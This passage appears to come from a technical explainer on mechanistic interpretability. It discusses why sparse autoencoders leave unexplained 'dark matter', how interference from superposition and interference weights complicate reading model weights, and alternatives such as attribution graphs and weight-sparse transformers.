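Even very large dictionaries fail to reconstruct part of the activations. Shi and colleagues list three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, each of which explained at least 65% of the variance in a middle layer. Some of the rest must come from features that these dictionaries hadn't learned but larger ones would. However, if a network computes in superposition, any dictionary of practical size should miss the part of its activations that depends on which features are active together. Nobody knows how much of the reconstruction error in real language models comes from this.

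### Training a sparse autoencoder

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $a$ and computes a strength for each of the $M$ entries in the dictionary:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b) + c\big).$$

The decoder then adds up the entries' directions, weighted by their strengths:

$$\hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b.$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary's directions, and $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets. $M$ is usually much larger than the number of activations, and the function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero. In a TopK autoencoder, $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest values, while in a JumpReLU autoencoder it keeps every value above a learned threshold.

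Training adjusts the weights and offsets to lower, on average over a large collection of activations,

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_0 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the number of active entries multiplied by $\lambda$. (A TopK autoencoder doesn't need this term because $k$ fixes that number.) Older autoencoders penalized the sum of the strengths instead, which tends to make them too small, an effect known as shrinkage.

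With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active entry, activating an entry lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$. Any part of the activations that would take many entries to reconstruct, each correcting very little, therefore stays in the error $a - \hat a$. Researchers usually report the size of this error as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is its average squared length divided by the total variance of the activations.

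### What shared neurons add to an activation

In the layer from the worked example, a neuron with $n$ active inputs outputs $n - 1$, or 0 when $n$ is 0.

Suppose a dictionary has an entry for every pair of features $k$ and $l$. The entry's direction $v_{kl}$ has a 1 for each of the roughly 25 neurons that take input from both features and a 0 for every other neuron. If only $k$ and $l$ are on, the activation vector is $v_{kl}$, so the dictionary reconstructs it exactly.

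With three features on, some neurons may take input from all three. Such a neuron outputs 2, but it belongs to three active pairs, so adding up the entries gives 3. A neuron with four active inputs outputs 3 and belongs to six active pairs. In general,

$$a = \sum_{k<l} x_k x_l\, v_{kl} + r, \qquad r_i = -\frac{(n_i-1)(n_i-2)}{2},$$

where $x_k$ is 1 if feature $k$ is on and 0 otherwise, and $n_i$ is the number of active inputs of neuron $i$. (If $n_i$ is 0, so is $r_i$.) One can also write the remainder $r$ as a sum over larger groups of features,

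$$r = -\sum_{k<l<m} x_k x_l x_m\, v_{klm} + \cdots,$$

where $v_{klm}$ marks the neurons that take input from all three features. The dots stand for groups of four and more, with alternating signs.

The terms of the remainder are products, so it isn't a linear function of the features or of their ANDs. Extending the dictionary to cover it is impractical. About 119 million of the 166 million groups of three features share at least one neuron, and each of those groups has its own direction, usually with only one or two neurons in it. If eleven features are on at random, a particular group of three is on together in about one input in a million. An entry for that group would almost never be active during training, and when it was, it would correct only one or two of 10,000 neurons. Yet a typical input would need about 118 of these entries to be on, in addition to the 55 for pairs.

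An entry for a pair can lower the squared error by about 25, but an entry for a group of three lowers it by one or two. If $\lambda$ is between those values, training keeps the pairs and drops the groups of three.

The size of the unexplained part depends on how many features are on. The table gives the approximate fraction of variance unexplained, averaged over the random weights, for three ways of rebuilding the activations. The last uses only an offset and a direction for each of the 1,000 input features, chosen by least squares.

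| Features on | One entry per AND, every strength 1 | One entry per AND, best common strength | Input features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 4% | 68% |
| 11 | 22% | 8% | 41% |
| 21 | 71% | 12% | 19% |

Fixing the strengths at 1 overstates the error from interference. The remainder is never positive, so lowering the strengths of all the active entries cancels much of it. With eleven features on, the best common strength is 0.73, which reduces the unexplained share from 22% to 8%. A trained dictionary could also choose better directions. Interference within a single layer still leaves an error that a sparse dictionary can't remove, but in this example the error is modest.

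A neuron's output tends to rise with the number of active features in its subset, so eleven dictionary entries, one for each active input, explain 59% of the variance. If $\lambda$ is above about 11, the training loss is lower with these eleven entries than with the 55 ANDs. The autoencoder would then recover the layer's inputs and leave most of what the layer computed in the reconstruction error.

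Hänni and colleagues bound these interference terms to prove that one can read off the ANDs accurately. They don't apply the bounds to dictionaries, so it is an inference that interference causes reconstruction error. In a deep network, the false activations of inactive mechanisms would also contribute to the error. If hundreds of thousands of mechanisms share a layer, these false activations add up to something close to noise in every direction, which no single dictionary entry accounts for.

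Overlapping directions can cause error even in a layer that only stores features. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves this for the case where the encoder and decoder both have the true feature directions and one feature is on. Every other entry whose direction overlaps positively with the active feature switches on slightly, and the decoder adds those directions too. In the pentagon of the toy networks, the false readings of 0.31 on the two neighbours make the rebuilt vector 19% too long. A JumpReLU threshold above 0.31 would remove this error, but also any real features weaker than the threshold.

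### The dark matter of sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers call the unexplained part of the activations "dark matter". *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tests how well a linear map can predict an autoencoder's error from the activation vector. A feature that the dictionary has missed is still a direction in the activations, so a linear map can often recover it. Error that comes from a nonlinear process is harder to predict this way.

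They used 329 public autoencoders for Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters). They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier for autoencoders to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activation vectors. They fitted the linear maps on 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

The linear maps explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, and less as dictionaries got wider or used more entries at once. A linear map also explained 70% to 95% of the variance of the error's squared length. Engels and colleagues summarise the result for the error vector as "about half", but Shi and colleagues point out that the underlying figure is an average over coordinates. Coordinates differ in variance, so this average needn't equal the predictable share of the total error.

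They then looked at what happens as dictionaries grow. With about 60 entries active per token, the fraction of variance unexplained at layer 20 of the larger Gemma model fits the formula

$$0.186 + 2.708\,M^{-0.317}.$$

This gives 31% for 16,384 entries, 22% for a million and 19% for a billion. In the middle layers the researchers examined most closely, the part that neither the dictionary nor the linear map could explain stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew. In other layers it shrank somewhat, though the researchers had too few dictionaries there to be sure. Larger dictionaries also failed mostly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

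Engels and colleagues trained one new autoencoder on the linear part of the error and another on the nonlinear part to see whether the two differ in kind. They found real but small differences. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its entries were about five percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. Leaving either part out of the model's activations hurt its performance about equally, relative to the part's size.

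They propose that the error has three parts: features not yet learned, a dense part of the activations that no sparse dictionary can represent, and mistakes that the autoencoder itself introduces. They suggest that the nonlinear part of the error consists mostly of the autoencoder's own mistakes. They tested this by using the output of one autoencoder as a new set of activations whose features they knew, and adding noise before or after passing it through the autoencoder again. Their estimates correlated with the added noise at 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for the introduced mistakes.

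The method failed on other artificial activations, built from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions with about 100 active at a time. Even without noise, the dictionary and linear map together explained less variance when some of the directions were hidden. Hiding directions was enough to produce error that looked nonlinear, because a linear map can't cleanly separate the hidden directions from the others they overlap with. So a network that stores far more features than it has dimensions could show this kind of error even if it had no dense signal and the autoencoder made no mistakes.

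Interference from shared neurons would fit most of these results. The remainder in the worked example involves products of features, grows with the number of active features and hardly shrinks as the dictionary gets more entries. If some tokens activate many more features than others, dictionaries of every size should do worst on the same tokens. But Engels and colleagues don't consider computation in superposition, and their test can't distinguish it from other causes, because an autoencoder's own mistakes are also nonlinear and a linear map can predict some of the interference. For example, when the strengths are fixed at 1, the remainder is most negative in the neurons that are most active.

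### Improving the encoder

If the nonlinear part arose because the encoder chose poor strengths, choosing them better should reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a step-by-step search for the entries that best rebuild each activation. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed. This is evidence that the encoder isn't the cause, though the dictionary's directions could still be wrong.

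*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a larger effect from the same kind of change. A similar search on frozen dictionaries of 4,096 entries reduced the relative error by 15% to 25% compared with the trained encoder. The experiment used a special kind of dictionary and smaller activation vectors, with 512 dimensions. It did not separate linear from nonlinear error. The two results may well be compatible, but they make it risky to generalise from one family of autoencoders.

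Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the error at layer 20 from the outputs of autoencoders on the components feeding into that layer. Each autoencoder's outputs explained between 4% and 14% of the variance in the nonlinear part of the error, so the error is not just random noise added at that layer, although most of the variance remained unexplained.

### Later evidence

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, repeated the dark-matter analysis on autoencoders trained only on medical text. They used about 195,000 examples, mostly exam questions, and the same layer of the larger Gemma model. Their autoencoders explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than public ones trained on general text, and less of the remaining error was linearly predictable.

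This supports the idea that missed features account for much of the linear part, since a dictionary that doesn't have to cover poetry and computer code has more entries left for medicine. The experiment is weaker evidence about the nonlinear part. O'Neill and colleagues increased the number of active entries from 20 to about 650 as the dictionary grew, so their results don't show whether the nonlinear part stays constant at a fixed sparsity.

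A low reconstruction error doesn't show that a dictionary has found the right features. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with known features. All of them reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of features. The median cosine similarity between a learned direction and the closest true one was 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 required for a match. The autoencoders also used about ten times as many entries at once as the data contained features.

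High error doesn't show much about the network's computation either. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and dictionaries with one entry per direction. Two common types of autoencoder found only three of the directions and left about 33% of the variance unexplained, even though the data involved no computation and no dense component. Anyone who attributes an error of this size in a language model to interference from shared neurons therefore first has to rule out that ordinary training failure is enough to cause it.

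### Rival explanations

Part of the error comes from features the dictionary has not learned. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but according to O'Neill and colleagues the 34-million-entry dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Dictionaries are more likely to miss rare features. Rare features might also explain the apparent error floor of 18.6%. That floor is extrapolated from a fitted curve, and a long tail of ever rarer features could make the error fall so slowly that it looks constant over the range tested.

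Dense features are active on most tokens, so a method that allows only a few active entries represents them poorly. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) provides evidence that language models contain such signals. The researchers removed the subspace spanned by an autoencoder's most frequently active entries from a Gemma model's activations, then trained a new autoencoder on the remainder. The new autoencoder had far fewer frequently active entries. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse entries did not have this effect. However, autoencoders had already learned these dense signals, so the signals don't by themselves account for the part of the activations that autoencoders leave unexplained.

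As dictionaries grow, their error falls more slowly on noise than on real activations. Shi and colleagues report that in one comparison by Gao and colleagues, the error fell as a power of dictionary size, with an exponent of $-0.26$ on activations from GPT-2 Small but only about $-0.04$ on Gaussian noise of the same dimension. Doubling the dictionary therefore reduced the error by about 16% on the activations and 3% on the noise. An unstructured component of the activations would thus leave an error that larger dictionaries barely reduce.

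Shrinkage can't explain much of the error in recent autoencoders. Those for Gemma rebuild vectors that are about 10% too short. If only the length were wrong, the error would be 1% of the squared length. Engels and colleagues also checked whether their linear maps were merely correcting for shrinkage. If so, the predicted error would have a cosine similarity near 1 with the activation, but they found about 0.5. Low strengths also need not come from the sparsity penalty. In the worked example, interference makes the best strength 0.73.

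Some features may not be single directions. A quantity that varies around a circle, such as the time of year, takes up a two-dimensional subspace. A dictionary can approximate it with several directions around the circle, activating the nearest one. If a point can lie anywhere on the circle, seven equally spaced directions leave about 6% of the squared length unexplained, and fourteen leave under 2%. The error falls roughly as the inverse square of the number of directions. A curved feature therefore needs many dictionary entries to be represented accurately, but as Shi and colleagues note, curvature alone doesn't establish that some error will remain however large the dictionary gets.

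*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an autoencoder allowed too few active entries mixes correlated features into single directions. The resulting error could resemble the effect of interference, because both would depend on which features occur together.

### What would identify interference

The rival explanations make different predictions, and some of the tests are cheap:

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
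|---|---|
| Unlearned features | A second dictionary trained on the error finds interpretable directions that affect the output |
| Dense features | Adding a small linear channel, with no sparsity limit, removes much of the error |
| Shrinkage | Refitting the strengths of the entries already active removes much of the error |
| Curved features | The error is concentrated in a few dimensions and traces out a regular shape there |
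| Interference from shared neurons | The error depends on the combination of active features in a way that the weights predict |

Predicting the remainder from the weights would be the strongest evidence for interference. In the worked example, the same three features add the same term, $-v_{klm}$, to the remainder whenever they are on together, and one can calculate this term from the weights without running the network. An unlearned feature adds its own direction regardless of what else is active, and noise would not be expected to repeat.

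A test on a real network could compare the error when features A and B occur together with the sum of the errors when each occurs alone. If the two differ, the error depends on the combination, but the encoder's thresholds could be the cause. One would therefore have to repeat the test with feature strengths chosen by a search instead of by the encoder, and compare the extra error with the overlap between the weights that compute A and B. This requires correct features, which the dictionary was supposed to provide.

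Making the dictionary larger is a poor substitute for varying the number of features the network packs into its dimensions because, as Shi and colleagues point out, it changes only the number of dictionary entries. They also find no argument connecting the fitted floor to any proved bound on interference. A more direct test would be to build networks with hand-set weights that differ in the number of functions per neuron, and train a dictionary on each. The results would still apply only to networks that resemble the hand-set ones.

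### Readable features that the network does not use

A dictionary can also contain too many features. Because random weights already make every pairwise AND readable, a method that looks for readable features may find some that the network doesn't use. Hänni and colleagues analyse a random layer with no biases and normally distributed weights. In that layer, you can read off the AND of two features by adding the outputs of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign, subtracting the outputs of neurons whose weights have different signs, and dividing the result by a constant.

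If only one of the two features is on, a neuron's output doesn't depend on its weight for the other. That output is equally likely to be added or subtracted, so the total is close to zero. If both are on, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite sign partly cancel. Measured in standard deviations of the weights, the average output is 0.80 for neurons whose weights have the same sign and 0.33 for the rest. This difference is the signal for the AND.

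In a layer of 10,000 random neurons, the typical error in reading off the AND of two features is about 0.03 when one of them is the only feature on. The error rises to about 0.3 when ten more features are on. The layer still holds a rough version of all 499,500 ANDs.

Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain an observation by Samuel Marks, who found that probes (linear readouts trained to detect a given property) can read arbitrary XORs of concepts from language models. This is puzzling because a model would have little reason to learn the XOR of, say, "the text is in French" and "the sentence is about food". However, the XOR of two features is their sum minus twice their AND, so a linear probe that can use the features and their AND can also compute their XOR. Hänni and colleagues warn that even a direction that explains 80% of the variance may not be strong evidence that the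 model uses the concept, and that the same caution applies to features found by autoencoders.

Common automated interpretability scores don't settle whether a network uses a feature. They measure how well a language model can predict, from a short description, when a dictionary entry is active. An entry can be easy to describe because the input text is structured, even if the network has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that these scores don't separate trained transformers from random ones.

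Random networks do look different from trained ones when researchers know in advance what the model has to represent. Shi and colleagues describe dictionaries trained on a chess-playing transformer, which reconstructed the board position with a score of 0.85. Dictionaries trained on a random network of the same design scored 0.01. Linear probes on the trained model reached 0.98, so the dictionaries missed some of the board information in its activations. Training put that information there, but being able to read it doesn't prove that the model uses it to choose its moves.

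Explained variance can also be a bad guide to how much the network uses a direction. Shi and colleagues give an example in which replacing the highest-variance direction at one site had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary autoencoder used 593 dictionary entries for that direction, while one trained to preserve the network's output as well as its activations used two.

In another experiment, researchers split the activation patterns for concepts into a small component, chosen for its influence on the model's words, and a remainder. The small component held 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the corresponding component of another concept brought the second concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

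## Unwanted connections between correctly identified features

Even if researchers solved these problems and had a dictionary of exactly the features a network uses, the weights would still be hard to interpret. The features share the residual stream, so what one feature writes there overlaps slightly with what almost every later feature reads. In the weights, these accidental overlaps look just like connections the network learned for a purpose.

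If an earlier feature adds the direction $u$ to the stream and a later one reads the stream with the vector $v$, then one unit of the first adds $v \cdot u$ to the input of the second. This number is called their virtual weight. The network doesn't store it, but we can easily calculate it from the matrices the network does store. A full set of virtual weights would be a wiring diagram that holds for every input, which researchers want so that they can read a network like a computer program. The accidental connections in that diagram are called interference weights.

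### Interference weights in toy networks

Olah and colleagues demonstrate the problem with the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. If $W$ is the matrix that compresses the features $x$, the output is

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

The matrix $U = W^\top W$ holds the virtual weights, where $U_{ij}$ is the effect of input feature $j$ on output feature $i$. The task is to return every feature unchanged, so a network with enough dimensions would have ones on the diagonal of $U$ and zeros everywhere else.

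This is impossible with too few dimensions. If $n$ features have directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, the squares of all the entries of $U$ add up to at least $n^2/d$, because at most $d$ eigenvalues of $U$ are nonzero, they add up to $n$, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. The main toy network in the note has 100 features and 20 dimensions, so the total is at least 500. The diagonal contributes 100, so the other 9,900 entries contribute at least 400, and their root-mean-square size is at least 0.2. A better dictionary couldn't help, because the true features of this network are already known.

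Olah and colleagues give two definitions of interference. One compares each virtual weight with an ideal weight, roughly the one that training would produce if every pair of features had a separate weight. The interference is the difference between the two. The other definition uses the loss. Set a single virtual weight to zero and calculate

$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(\text{with } U_{ij} = 0) - L.$$

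If the loss rises, the weight is real. If the loss falls or stays the same, it is an interference weight.

In the pentagon of five features, both definitions pick out the same 20 weights, ten of 0.31 and ten of $-0.81$, all with an ideal value of 0. Removing a positive weight eliminates a false reading, and removing a negative one helps when the two features it connects are both on. The definitions disagree when a useful weight has the wrong size. If training left a diagonal entry at 0.8 instead of 1, the missing 0.2 would count as interference under the comparison with an ideal weight, but the whole weight would count as real under the definition based on loss.

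The ideal weights are also hard to determine. Olah and colleagues warn that training the expanded network could introduce new superposition, or connections that the original network did not represent. In addition, features in real dictionaries are slightly impure, so keeping some interference may lower the loss by a tiny amount.

They then trained a second network that differed only in its random seed, and compared the two matrices entry by entry. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, whereas an interference weight in one network didn't help predict its counterpart in the other. This makes sense if the task fixes the real weights and the interference depends on where the features happened to end up. After longer training, the interference weights became more structured, but only the real weights agreed perfectly between the networks.

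In these networks, size separated real weights from interference weights fairly well. But in a one-layer language model the same group had studied before, large interference weights overlapped in size with real ones. The researchers tried to reproduce this overlap with a harder task, in which a 16-dimensional bottleneck had to carry a sparse random set of connections among 128 features. They succeeded in partly trained networks, but the overlap didn't last until training converged. They call the whole note preliminary and ask readers to hold its claims with low confidence.

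### Cheap rules for finding them

Applying either definition to every weight in a large model is impractical. Ten million features have about $10^{14}$ ordered pairs, and each pair would need either a stored and trained ideal weight or a separate ablation. Olah and colleagues tested, on a toy network, four ranking rules that take less computation. The rules ranked weights by size, by average effect, by average effect with more emphasis on strongly active targets, and by how often they had any effect. The researchers counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The rules looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit they captured than by how many real weights they found, since missing a thousand nearly useless weights loses little of that benefit.

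The rules based on average effects come from work on larger models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games, and found that many of them led to unrelated concepts. Millions of features share the stream, so two features that are never active on the same text can still have a large virtual weight between them. To filter these out, the researchers multiplied each virtual weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by a measure of how often the two are active together:

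$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}, \qquad V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the features' activations, and the averages run over a large amount of text. Ranking the game feature's connections by the right-hand formula brought many more sensible ones to the top.

This filter gives some extremely small virtual weights high scores just because their features often occur together, so the ranking partly reflects the statistics of the text. Both formulas also miss inhibition. When one feature successfully keeps another switched off, the two are rarely active together, so the connection between them scores close to zero.

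### A language model with 331 million virtual weights

The clearest evidence from a trained language model comes from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026). The model is a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and computer code. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. It has four attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, alongside a feed-forward layer of 1,024 neurons.

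They replaced the feed-forward layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and then multiplied out every path through the model. Each path starts at one of 4,096 tokens or 1,024 positions in the text, 5,120 starting points in all. It ends at a feature or a logit, the model's score for a possible next token before the scores are turned into probabilities.

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to logit | 21 million |
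| Current token or position to feature | 21 million |
| Feature to logit | 17 million |
| Earlier token or position to logit, through each of four heads | 84 million |
| Earlier token or position to feature, through each of four heads | 84 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions that determine where each head attends | 105 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. With an added term for what the transcoder fails to reconstruct, the expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

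Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how far the model's output probabilities would move without it. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to a logit, this is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the target token. The factor $p(1-p)$ makes a large difference. With $s = 1$, a weight of 2 towards a token with probability 0.1 scores 0.18. A weight of 6 towards a token with probability one in a million scores 0.000018, ten thousand times less, because other paths have already ruled that token out.

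Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. For the same kind of weight it equals

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\!\big(1 - p(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}(\text{target is the correct token})\big].$$

For a positive weight, the first term is the harm from taking probability away from other tokens, and the second is the gain when the target token is correct. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so determining the sign of their average effect takes a lot of text.

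### "IN" followed by "utions"

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". No single path through the model gives "E" its highest score. The direct path from the current token and its position gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the feed-forward path to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because "E" scores fairly well on all of them.

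The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any of the 4,096 logits goes to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the gain term in the helpfulness formula is always zero and the weight can only do harm. It does little harm because it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

Training leaves such a weight in place because it can't change the weight from "IN" to "utions" without changing others. "IN" has a separate virtual weight to each of the 4,096 logits, but only 256 numbers of its own to set them with, and those numbers also feed the attention heads and the feed-forward layer. Changing any of these numbers shifts thousands of other virtual weights, many of which matter more.

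The example also shows that interference doesn't depend on faulty features. Both ends of this connection are tokens, so no dictionary was involved and a badly trained transcoder can't explain the odd result.

Sorting the weights of "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible upper-case endings. But weight size is sometimes a good guide. The largest weights of a feature active on Chinese text lead to fragments of Chinese characters and are helpful. But another feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, and its largest weights lead to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, though some of the remaining highly effective weights are harmful.

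A feature that is active on line breaks in repeated blocks of code is the hardest to read from its weights. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but the same positions also affect it through attention and nearly cancel the direct effect. These positive weights alone therefore wrongly suggest that the feature tracks position. The direct weight from the line-break token is small and positive, while those from other whitespace tokens are strongly negative. Attention signals that the text is a certain kind of code, and the negative weights keep the feature off unless the current token is a line break. Sorting by effectiveness brought these negative weights to the top.

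### How many weights the model needs

The effectiveness of weights varies over ten orders of magnitude, with no gap that could serve as a natural cutoff. Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights across the range and measured their helpfulness on a billion tokens. The ineffective weights did almost nothing, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

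They then removed weights in order of effectiveness, starting with the least effective:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

The full model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing all tokens with equal probability. Removing 85% of the weights therefore loses about 1.4% of the model's improvement over uniform guessing. The 50 million weights left are still about 17 times as many as the original model has parameters. Keeping only 1%, roughly the original parameter count, made performance much worse.

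A better ranking might not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average and about 13% had no effect. If the sample is representative, around 158 million virtual weights improve the model's predictions, many of them only slightly. About 2.4% of the sampled weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, and 13.6% account for 99%. Across all the virtual weights, 2.4% is about 8 million. These totals add up the effects of removing one weight at a time, so they may not predict the effect of removing millions together.

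Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is still dense when described with tokens and transcoder features, and that choosing different units would help more than improving the filter. This could work because grouping tokens can greatly reduce the number of weights. If a thousand tokens end words and another thousand begin them, the rule that a new word follows the end of the last one takes a million token-to-token weights, but only one weight between two suitable categories. Nobody has found units that simplify the model this much. Parameter components, which come from splitting the trained weights instead of the activations, would face the same difficulty because they also interact through the residual stream.

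Extrapolating the percentages to large models would be risky. The network is tiny, its loss was still falling when training stopped, and the researchers say that several transcoder features mix unrelated meanings. Measuring helpfulness for every weight took too much computation even for this network.

### Graphs for single prompts

One way to avoid most interference weights is to explain one prompt at a time instead of drawing one diagram for all inputs. Ameisen and colleagues do this with attribution graphs. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they replace the feed-forward layers with these features, fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) at the values the real model computed, and add back the transcoder's reconstruction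 error. The resulting model reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt, and each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features.

The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the activation of the source multiplied by a weight for this prompt. A feature that is off contributes nothing, however large its virtual weights, and this removes most accidental connections. The largest transcoder for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 450 trillion possible pairs between them. On average 235 features were active per token, which leaves only about 28,000 possible pairs within one token. Interference between two features that are active together stays in the graph, as it should, because it influenced that output.

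The graph can still have millions of edges. The researchers discard the parts with little influence on the output, which typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 20% of the explained behaviour. They test the remaining graph by intervening on the model, for example by suppressing features. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed one set of features computing the last digit and another computing the rough size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected from the graph.

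A graph only describes the prompt that produced it, so the model may still use a missing connection on other inputs. Ameisen and colleagues got readable global weights for addition by keeping only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems. That works when one can list the relevant inputs in advance.

Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out why the model attended where it did. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later has the word "Aunt" again, the graph shows that the model's prediction of "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended there because "Aunt" came before that "Sally". For multiple-choice questions, the graph can omit the whole reason for the answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns.

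Features that are off can also matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which known names suppress. To explain why the model confidently makes up facts about an unknown person, we need to know why those features were off, but the graph shows only active features. Anything the transcoder couldn't reconstruct appears as error nodes, whose origin the graph doesn't explain. On one disguised request for malicious code, almost all of the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes.

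Finally, the transcoder may compute the right values by a different method than the model does. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting, which many algorithms do equally well. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the real model and its replacement in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* identifies a specific cause in a toy model whose logic is known. The transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gives the same output.

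### Training with few connections

Another approach is to train a model with few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest entries of each weight matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Spreading a concept over many neurons takes many weights, so this constraint encourages the model to represent each concept with few neurons.

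They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do it with every other part fixed at its average activation. At the same loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models. The quotation-mark circuit uses two neurons and one attention head, and has 12 nodes and 9 connections in total. Deleting the circuit alone badly damaged performance.

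Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector over the text so far, and applies a threshold. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and the complete model did.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps translating between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write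 the other kind of quotation mark. They call these results preliminary.

One can also apply sparsity to the virtual weights of an existing model. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, Drori (2025) learns a mask that switches off most connections between transcoder features, and describes the early results as moderately encouraging.

### Readable circuits that the model does not use

The OpenAI result depends on the pruning procedure as well as on the sparse models, and pruning can produce circuits that don't reflect the model's computation. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with small two-layer models trained on simple stories. He confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits and that these circuits look easy to interpret. He then checked whether the circuits matched what the models did.

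The first test was a nonsense task in which the pruned model had to continue a sentence like "when leo went to the woods" with "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. Circuit size therefore carries some information, but pruning had in effect created a skill that the model had no reason to have.

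On the sensible task, the attention head in the original model attended to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token and produced the answer only because its remaining parts responded almost exclusively to names. Elsewhere, a node that detected questions in the pruned circuit didn't detect them in the original model.

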